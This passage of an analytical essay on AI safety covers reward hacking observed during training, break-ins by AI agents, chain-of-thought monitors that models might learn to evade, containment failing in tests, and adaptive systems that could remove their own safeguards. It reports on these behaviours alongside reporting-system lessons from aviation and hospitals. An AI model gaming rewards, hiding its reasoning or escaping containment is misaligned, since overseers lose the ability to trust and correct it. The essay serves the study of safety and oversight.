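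Developers therefore keep some detectors out of training. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise a model for its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, because it worries that doing so would teach the model to hide its real reasoning. Investigators relied heavily on chains of thought after the incidents of 2026, so losing them would also weaken future audits. But in spring 2026 Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally used the chain of thought because of several misconfigurations. It has since added technical protections. When it built a monitor for risky training environments that summer, it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it, but didn't explain how.

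The drawback of this separation is that the developer can't use a detector directly to correct the behaviour it finds. The detector can also still influence which model the developer keeps. If engineers discard every version that sets it off and keep trying until one passes, they favour versions that hide the problem as well as versions that fix it. Suppose that one attempt in ten fixes the problem and another one in ten hides it. Half the versions that pass will then be hiding it. A few such decisions do far less harm than millions of automatic rewards, but the developer should still count them and keep at least one detector that plays no part in them.

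### Anthropic's training environments

In training, a model practises on tasks, called environments, that score its results and reward it accordingly. If the scoring has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it, which is called reward hacking. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of this while training Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the instructions mentioned no reviewer. It also kept adding disclaimers to gain a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

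By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and problems accumulated faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, and it rebuilt the software and the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, some because they allowed reward hacking and others because they had broken tasks or faulty settings. Each had to be fixed before it could return to use.

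Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic has not published how often this happened or why. Overload and incentives probably both contributed. Upholding a flag delays somebody's work that day, while the harm from wrongly dismissing one may appear months later, in a model whose faults have many other possible causes.

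To see how much harm this could do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew were open to reward hacking. In simulations, this model would take a long series of harmful actions to complete a task. The same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Because the training used a high concentration of flawed environments, the experiment doesn't show the effect of a few among many good ones. Anthropic suspects that its imperfect filtering contributed to the break-ins it disclosed in July, but it hasn't shown this.

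The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. It could also estimate how many valid flags reviewers dismiss by sending a random sample of dismissed flags to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first decision. If the second reviewer found 8 valid flags in a sample of 100, out of 1,000 dismissed, about 80 of the 1,000 would probably be valid.

### Exceptions that nobody removes

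Organisations also narrow their signals gradually. When a detection rule keeps reacting to something harmless, such as a backup program, an analyst adds an exclusion so that the rule ignores it. This is usually sensible. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) examines what happens to such exclusions afterwards, using nine years of changes to a large public collection of security rules.

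Analysts had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times. Of the rules whose exclusions ever changed, 86% ended up narrower than they began. An exclusion had an 86.7% chance of lasting at least three years. If removals continued at the same pace, half would last more than 14 years.

A quarter of the kinds of attack the collection covered had just one rule, and analysts were no more likely to revisit exclusions from those rules than from others. Dhananjeyan and U's explanation is that someone is responsible for adding an exclusion when the noise appears, but no one is responsible for removing it. Removal also requires finding out why the exclusion exists and whether anything now depends on it.

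The counts are approximate. In a check against hand-labelled examples, about 83% of the changes that the method identified as narrowing really were. A public collection may also differ from a company's private rules. But the imbalance is too large for such errors to explain. An easy remedy could be to give each exclusion an owner, a reason and an expiry date, so that it lapses unless somebody renews it. Rules that provide the only protection against an attack should be reviewed first.

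The same could easily happen to monitors of AI agents. Engineers make a reasonable decision each time they exempt a noisy tool or a trusted tester, but after a few years the exemptions may cover a large part of what the agents do.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An organisation can also lose a signal because people are afraid to pass it on. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

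The researchers dispute this account. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that, in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they warned that the company's handling of the matter had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

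OpenAI has not described the alleged violations in detail, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. The company has a legitimate interest in enforcing confidentiality, and giving evaluators broad access would be harder if employees ignored the rules. But even if OpenAI's account is right, cautious employees who can't tell which conversations led to the dismissals will avoid similar ones, including conversations that OpenAI would want them to have.

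Nobody has measured whether this happened, but the earlier model of audits suggests how large the effect could be. With ten similar incidents across the industry and a 10% chance that somebody notices and reports each one, companies would find 5.1 of them on average. If fear cut that chance to 5%, they would find 3.1, and the chance that no one reported any would rise from 35% to 60%. OpenAI could reduce any damage by publishing clear examples of what employees may tell an evaluator and naming someone to ask when they are unsure.

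### How aviation separates reports from punishment

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

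The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in April 1976, collects voluntary reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and can punish pilots, pays for the system, but NASA runs it because NASA has no enforcement role.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of submission, and destroys the original. If a report describes a continuing danger, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. After one alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted cross and move it closer to the runway.

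Reporters also gain some protection from punishment. The FAA has promised not to use the reports for discipline. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it may still record it, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the person must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a lack of competence. These limits let the FAA forgive honest mistakes while still being able to punish serious misconduct.

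The system received about 400 reports a month at first. It now generally receives more than 10,000, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), and has collected over 2.3 million. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. However, several reports may describe the same event, and others feed into research.

NASA credits ASRS reports with contributing to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight, and to training that teaches crews to question one another's decisions. The reports also contributed to the early development of collision-warning equipment. This is good evidence that people used the reports, but weaker evidence of how many accidents they prevented, a number NASA itself calls "unknowable". Aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same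 50 years, and there is no similar national aviation system without ASRS to compare against.

AI companies could follow aviation in keeping the collection of reports separate from punishment, but anonymity would be harder to achieve. Any of thousands of pilots could have reported a confusing landing approach, whereas a report about an unreleased model might come from one of ten people, and its technical details might reveal which one. It might also contain trade secrets. An AI reporting system would therefore need to explicitly protect people from dismissal as well as remove their names.

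### Reports that lead nowhere

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has checked what hospital reporting systems miss. It first identified harm by examining patients' medical records, then asked whether the hospitals had recorded it.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* found that incident reporting systems captured only 14% of harmful events among patients discharged in October 2008. Staff did not consider most of the missed events reportable. The rest were of a kind that staff usually reported but did not report in these cases.

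The results for October 2018 were better but still poor. Of 266 harmful events, hospitals had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and inspectors couldn't classify the remaining 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspectors also counted other kinds of monitoring, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable.

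Hospitals often changed nothing after capturing an event. The inspectors had enough information to follow what happened after 48 of the 94 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those 48 and made improvements after 11. If the 48 were typical, about 8% of all the harmful events led to a change, or 12% if the hospitals had captured every event whose capture was unclear.

Some of this is reasonable. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* reports that doctors judged 56% of the harmful events in the 2018 sample not to be preventable, often because the patients were already very ill. But hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones, so they weren't just filtering out trivial cases. A legal duty to report also isn't enough if nobody checks for missing reports. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* shows that hospitals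 passed on only 5 of the 15 captured events that federal or state rules required them to report.

Hospitals may look worse than aviation partly because the inspectors could check the reports against medical records. ASRS can't count the mistakes that pilots don't report.

### What a rising number of reports means

The number of reports equals the number of harmful events multiplied by the share that people report. A rise in reports can therefore mean more harm, more openness or both. Suppose a company had 200 harmful AI sessions last year and staff reported 20 of them. This year they report 40. The table shows three possible explanations and, for each, the number of harmful sessions an independent reviewer would expect to find in a random 5% of all sessions.

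| | Harmful sessions | Share reported | Reports | Expected in the random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 200 | 10% | 20 | 10 |
| This year, if people report more | 200 | 20% | 40 | 10 |
| This year, if there is more harm | 400 | 10% | 40 | 20 |
| This year, if harm falls and reporting improves greatly | 100 | 40% | 40 | 5 |

Finding 20 harmful sessions in a sample would be strong evidence that harm had increased, because fewer than 1% of samples would contain 20 or more if the total were unchanged. Finding five would be weaker evidence that harm had decreased, because about 6% of samples would contain five or fewer even with no change in the total.

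Counts of safety reports are easy to misread because they also depend on the level of activity. NASA described the large number of reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 2023 as a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, which put the increase since 2020 at 52%. NASA's own yearly totals imply a rise of 62%, from 65,656 to 106,087. Most of that rise was probably a return to normal traffic, since far fewer aircraft flew in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and the 2019 total was 107,879, slightly higher than in 2023. The rise is therefore weak evidence about safety culture in either direction.

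After the FAA gave air traffic controllers a new reporting programme, their reports to ASRS rose from about 1% of its previous yearly total to about 10%, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. A change in reporting is a much more likely explanation than a tenfold increase in controllers' errors within a year or two.

The hospital inspectors could separate harm from reporting because they drew their own random sample of 770 Medicare patients' records. Nurses searched each record for clues such as a fall, and doctors examined the suspicious cases. The inspectors found that 25% of patients had suffered harm in October 2018, compared with 27% in a similar study ten years earlier. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so harm may not have fallen at all. Hospitals' own reports probably captured a larger share of it, however, so a hospital that watched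 only its report count might have concluded that its care was getting worse.

Random sampling works for harm that affects a quarter of patients, but it would need enormous samples to detect something as rare as an AI agent breaking into a real company. For rare events, an organisation can plant known cases and count how many its staff find. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes that researchers test security teams this way, by injecting synthetic attacks among the ordinary alerts. An AI company could slip 50 deliberately flawed training environments into its review queue. If reviewers rejected 40 of them and also found 120 genuine flaws, the queue probably contained about 150 genuine flaws, 30 of which the reviewers missed.

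That estimate depends on the quality of the planted cases. If they are easier to spot than real flaws, the company will overestimate its reviewers. Reviewers who suspect a test may also be more careful than usual. Somebody outside the review team should therefore choose the cases, model them on flaws reviewers have missed, and remove every one before training begins.

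## Should AI safety be designed to learn from failures?

An organisation learns from planted flaws and red-team attacks without harming anybody. Jin and Lee want developers to go further and build systems that handle a wider range of dangers after each new stress, including stress after release. Critics' main objections are that some failures leave nobody to learn from them, and that safety work might only postpone failure until it does more damage.

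### The case for exposure

Jin and Lee assume that environments change. Attackers find new methods and users change their habits, so a test that a model passed before release soon becomes outdated. There is good evidence for this, including the jailbreak detector that missed a growing share of attacks when nobody updated it.

They add that developers' understanding of the world is incomplete even when the world does not change. Developers overlook some dangerous events and dismiss others as too unlikely to matter. A certificate of robustness can make this worse if developers think it covers more than it does.

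Their last premise, that systems grow brittle when nobody challenges them, is the weakest. A model that has stopped learning stays the same however long it goes without an attack. It may suit its surroundings less well, but only because they have changed. The premise is more convincing for models still in training, which can become so specialised in a narrow task that they fail badly outside it. It probably also applies to people, since a security team that never handles an incident is likely to get slower at responding to one.

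Jin and Lee conclude that safety should expand with exposure. They argue that frequent updates are not enough, because new weaknesses can appear faster than any cycle of patches. They also argue against accepting a fixed level of risk in return for simpler certification, because a once-in-a-decade catastrophe is almost guaranteed in the long run. At 10% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. But at one in 10,000 a year it is only 0.5%, so this argument counts against accepting a high risk, not against fixed safeguards in general.

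### The robustness gap

Jin and Lee make the second premise precise using a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward or a loss, and moves to another state with a certain probability. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total reward it yields on average. The people who choose the policy may have distorted beliefs about both the probabilities and the rewards, such as treating a rare accident as impossible or a terrible one as mild.

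The robustness gap is the value of the truly best policy minus the value of the policy that looks best under the distorted beliefs. Both values are the real ones. If V is a policy's true value,

gap = V(best) − V(chosen)

The gap can't be negative, because no policy is truly better than the best one.

Jin and Lee prove a minimum size for the gap under three conditions. People misjudge the value of the best policy by at most ε, they misjudge the chosen policy by at least c, and the chosen policy looks better to them than the best one by at most δ. Then

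gap ≥ c − (δ + ε)

To derive this, let W be the value people believe a policy has, and split the gap into three parts:

gap = [V(best) − W(best)] + [W(best) − W(chosen)] + [W(chosen) − V(chosen)]

The first bracket is at least −ε and the second is at least −δ. If people overvalue the chosen policy, the last bracket is at least c, and adding the three gives the bound.

If people instead undervalue the chosen policy by c or more, the last bracket is at most −c. The first bracket is at most ε, and the second is at most zero because people chose the policy that looked best to them. The gap is then at most ε − c. The gap can't be negative, so this case can't occur when c is larger than ε. People who undervalued a policy that badly would have chosen the best one instead.

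With c = 10, δ = 2 and ε = 3, the gap is at least 5. For example, suppose a company is choosing between a cautious and a fast release of a new model. The cautious release is worth 100 and the fast one 95, but the company values them at 103 and 105, so it chooses the fast release and loses 5. Undervaluing the fast release by 10 would require a gap of −7 or lower, which can't happen.

A single unlikely accident could account for the whole error of 10. If the fast release has a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that causes a loss of 10,000, and the company treats the accident as impossible, it overvalues the release by 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. A hundred such releases would have only about a 10% chance of including the accident, so the company usually wouldn't discover its mistake through ordinary experience. Jin and Lee likewise argue that no amount of tuning on familiar data helps while the people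 in charge regard the dangerous event as impossible, so somebody has to look for it deliberately.

### Whether catastrophe is inevitable

Jin and Lee call a large gap a "black swan", Taleb's term for a rare, severe and unexpected event, and argue that such events are inevitable in complex AI systems. They state in their main theorem that, for any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct distorted beliefs that make a catastrophically bad policy look best.

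This shows that disastrous beliefs are possible, but it doesn't show that anybody holds them. Accurate beliefs about the same environment are also possible, and they leave no gap.

Jin and Lee rely on two observations about the field to get from possible to inevitable. AI researchers disagree about extreme risks, so some of them must be wrong. New kinds of attack also keep appearing, many of which researchers thought impractical until somebody demonstrated them. The second observation is stronger, because a false belief creates a gap only if it changes what the people in charge choose. If the company overvalued both of its releases by 10, it would still choose the cautious one.

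A large gap can also involve a lost benefit rather than a disaster, as when a company shelves a very useful medical model out of excessive caution. The mathematics therefore gives developers a good reason to keep searching for mistakes in their beliefs, but it does not show that a catastrophe is certain.

### Measuring improvement over time

Jin's *Preparing for Black Swans* measures adaptation by dynamic regret, the extra loss a system incurs compared with making the best choice at every step. Jin calls a system antifragile if its regret is a strictly concave function of how much the environment changes. For example, if regret equals the square root of the total change, it rises only from 10 to 20 when the change rises from 100 to 400. The system still does worse as change increases, but it passes Taleb's averaging test because its regret averages 10 when the total change alternates between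 0 and 400, compared with about 14 when the total change is always 200.

Known mathematical results seem to rule this out in the hardest cases. If an adversary keeps changing the best choice unpredictably, no method can stop regret from growing in proportion to the change. Jin answers that real environments contain patterns, such as physical laws or recurring hidden conditions, which a system could learn to anticipate. But Jin warns that assuming such patterns could exclude the surprises that antifragile systems are supposed to handle.

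Jin and Lee later proposed a simpler measure with two loops. In the fast loop, engineers improve a system's policy on the basis of current beliefs. In the slow loop, the research community revises those beliefs as new attacks and accidents come to light. The measure is the average gap over all revisions so far:

R(T) = (gap₁ + gap₂ + … + gap_T) / T

They call a system antifragile if R falls over time and fragile if it rises. Gaps of 10, 8, 6 and 4 give running averages of 10, 9, 8 and 7, so that system is antifragile. But the average can keep falling after the gap starts to grow. Gaps of 10, 2, 3 and 4 give running averages of 10, 6, 5 and 4.75, even though the gap has doubled since its lowest point. Developers should therefore also watch the latest gap.

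The definition also leaves out stress. A company that steadily improved its safeguards through theoretical research, without facing any attacks, would count as antifragile. To show that stress caused a company's safeguards to improve, someone would have to compare that company with a similar one that had faced less stress.

Computing the gap is even harder because nobody knows the best policy. Jin and Lee let researchers substitute the best model they can build, but that model may share the researchers' blind spots. They suggest using detailed simulations and statistical estimates to supply some of the missing information. They acknowledge that reliably shrinking the gap remains an open problem, since catastrophic mistakes are rare and adversaries may adapt faster than the slow loop.

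### Learning needs survivors

Jin and Lee's examples of antifragility include muscles that grow through exercise and bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics. Exercise strengthens the person who does it, but bacteria become resistant only as a population, through natural selection, as the less resistant ones die.

Improving a system through the failure of its parts is acceptable if those parts are software filters, and often if they are companies, but it is much harder to defend if they are people. When a medical AI harms patients and its developers correct the fault, the correction helps later patients but not the ones already injured. And nobody would be left to learn from a failure that destroyed humanity.

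Even fast learning may not be enough. If each failure has a 5% chance of being unrecoverable, the chance of surviving 20 failures is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and it approaches zero as failures continue. The next table shows how the chance of survival changes if each survived failure makes the next one less dangerous.

| Chance that the first failure is unrecoverable | Reduction after each failure | Chance of surviving every failure |
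|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 0% |
| 5% | One tenth | 60% |
| 5% | One half | 90% |
| 0.5% | One tenth | 95% |

Learning helps a lot, but strong barriers at the start help more. Slow learners that start with a 0.5% risk of first failure do better than fast learners that start at 5%.

Survivors may also misjudge how safe their method was, because people who survive 20 failures remember 20 lessons whether their chance of surviving was 36% or 99%. Jin accepts much of this objection in *Preparing for Black Swans*. The paper recommends only failures that people can safely repair, and notes that Taleb's concept sets limits on volatility that would cause irrecoverable failure.

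### The doomed rock climber

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise a different problem, suggesting that AI safety measures may make an eventual failure worse. They compare these measures to chalk for a rock climber who is certain to fall. If she asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground, giving it to her will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it could turn a few broken bones into a death.

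Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the time of the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable has to reject a premise. They don't apply the argument to precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterile instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

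Optimists reject the first premise. For them to be right, the chance of a failure has to fall faster than the harm from a failure grows. Suppose that harm starts at 100 units and doubles every year. If the chance of a failure starts at 10% and halves every year, the expected harm stays at 10 units a year forever. If the chance instead falls by three quarters every year, the expected harm halves each year and never adds up to more than 20 units.

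Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI safety can be designed to learn from failures. Every safeguard depends on people or devices that sometimes fail. Safety also requires increasingly fine control, whereas a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they don't make failure certain, and people might also choose not to build the most dangerous systems.

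Another kind of reply is to accept that failures will happen and try to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that damage control has the same weaknesses as prevention and may change the timing of failures. If harm starts at 1 unit and doubles each year, a failure after five years causes 32 units. A failure equally likely after three or seven years causes 8 or 128, an average of 68. So when harm grows at an increasing rate, spreading failures around the same average time increases the average harm. They accept that handles fixed to the rock, which make falls less likely and also slow them, could be a good idea.

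### Whether an early failure helps

Other replies object to judging safety measures by the first failure alone. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If only the village can be saved, everyone should want to save it. Doing so raises the death toll of the first successful attack from 2,000 to 30,000, but lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000.

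Cappelen and colleagues respond that AI disasters don't follow a fixed schedule. Losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. In their example, expected deaths would fall if losing the village lowered the chance of losing the town by more than about seven percentage points. That possibility complicates the calculation, but it wouldn't by itself justify letting the village burn.

Cappelen and colleagues also consider the reply that safety measures may help if they make the first AI failure more serious and therefore more instructive. A climber, for example, may learn little from a minor fall but change her methods after breaking an ankle. They answer that their reasoning applies again to every later climb, and that institutions are slow to put lessons into practice.

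This answer weakens their own case against safety measures, which also depends on people learning from failure. A fallen climber starts again from the ground, but AI keeps its capabilities after an accident. If people learn little from an early disaster, development continues and the larger disaster still comes, so preventing the early one is a clear gain. An early failure reduces total harm only if people respond by stopping development, slowing it down or improving their safeguards.

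The argument also depends on the harm from failure continuing to grow as AI becomes more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if there is a worst possible outcome, their argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause it. After that, postponing failure gains time without increasing the harm it would do.

The argument is more useful as a warning about particular safeguards, such as a filter that allows a company to release a more powerful model but does nothing to limit the damage when the filter fails. The warning applies less to a limit on what an agent can spend or reach, because that limit still helps after something else has failed.

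### When small failures reassure people

Minor failures that teach little may also make people complacent. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that seemingly safe AI could attract more funding, which would speed up the development of dangerous systems. This is plausible, but they don't measure how often it happens.

A harmless failure is evidence that failures are harmless, but usually weak evidence. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that an agent's failures are always minor or that one in 20 is catastrophic. After ten minor failures in a row, the manager should still see about a 37% chance that one in 20 is catastrophic, so it would be a mistake to conclude from those ten that the agent is safe.

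Organisations also have reasons to describe an incident as minor. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress and later walked back. Calvin says the letter described Claude's break-ins as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Mowshowitz reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

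To resist complacency, a company can grade each incident on the worst outcome it could plausibly have had, as well as on the harm it did. An agent that enters a stranger's system and leaves without touching anything would then get the same urgent review as one that deletes the data.

### A quiet record

Complacency is even easier when nothing seems to go wrong. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the company's evidence was far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. They called their review relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's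 internal risk report and didn't test the models themselves.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* argues, based partly on experience with earlier models, that severe, undiscovered misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. It also draws on experiments with deliberately adversarial training and on direct assessments of the models. It lists as a limitation the possibility that dangerous tendencies could appear suddenly in larger models, and notes that Anthropic's rating of this risk had risen from "very low" to "low".

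A year without accidents is hard to interpret when a model has limited capability. Suppose a company doesn't know whether its safeguard stops 99% of a model's serious attempts to cause harm or only 50%. If the model is too weak to make a serious attempt, there will be no accidents either way, and the company will learn nothing about the safeguard. If the model makes five serious attempts, the stronger safeguard has a 95% chance of stopping them all and the weaker one only a 3% chance, so a year without accidents would be strong evidence that the company has the stronger one. To judge the safeguard from its record, the company therefore needs to count the model's serious attempts.

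The main reason to think the risk is low is that current models have limited capabilities, and that reason will disappear as models improve. Years without serious attempts to defeat safeguards will provide little evidence that the safeguards can keep the risk low. Developers can create that evidence by having red teams or specially trained models make such attempts. It is better to do this early, while the models are too limited for a failed test to cause a catastrophe.

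### Recoverable stress within fixed limits

The most defensible position is to seek out stress when people can reverse its effects, and to rely on strong barriers when they can't. Jin and Lee take a version of this position, recommending tests in sandboxes and in digital twins, which are simulations of a particular real system. A hospital could use an isolated test ward, and a power company could use a separate test network. Jin's *Preparing for Black Swans* adds that developers may already learn so much from ordinary disturbances that they have less need to create their own.

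Jin and Lee suggest releasing an update to a small group first when only real use will reveal a problem. Suppose a product has ten million users and a flaw would harm one in 10,000 of them. A full release would harm about 1,000 people, while a release to 1% of users would harm about 10 and almost certainly reveal the flaw. But if the flaw affects only one user in ten million, the trial has only a 1% chance of revealing it. A small trial also doesn't limit the harm if a single user could start an epidemic or a single agent could copy itself across the internet. Gradual release therefore suits frequent, contained harms, but the most severe dangers need a barrier before anyone gets access.

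Keeping stress recoverable also depends on working containment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four break-ins that began as tests, and containment failed in all four. The barrier around a test should therefore not rely on the safeguard being tested. For example, engineers testing whether a model obeys an instruction to stay offline should run it on a machine with no network connection.

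Sharing the results would let one company's failure improve other companies' defences. Jin and Lee propose an AI counterpart to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so that companies can check their own systems for weaknesses found elsewhere. To avoid helping attackers, whoever finds a flaw would first tell the affected companies privately and give them time to fix it. Companies that couldn't reveal details could still publish the general type of failure. Shared testing facilities would help smaller laboratories that can't afford to run such tests continuously.

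Jin and Lee would ideally have systems adapt continuously, and perhaps automatically, because human red teams are slow. They acknowledge uncertainty about how a highly adaptive AI might develop if its values were not fully aligned with people's. A system that can rewrite its own safeguards after every failure might also remove those that restrict it. Developers can let a filter update its list of suspicious requests automatically, but people should keep control of the spending limit, the network connection and the off switch.
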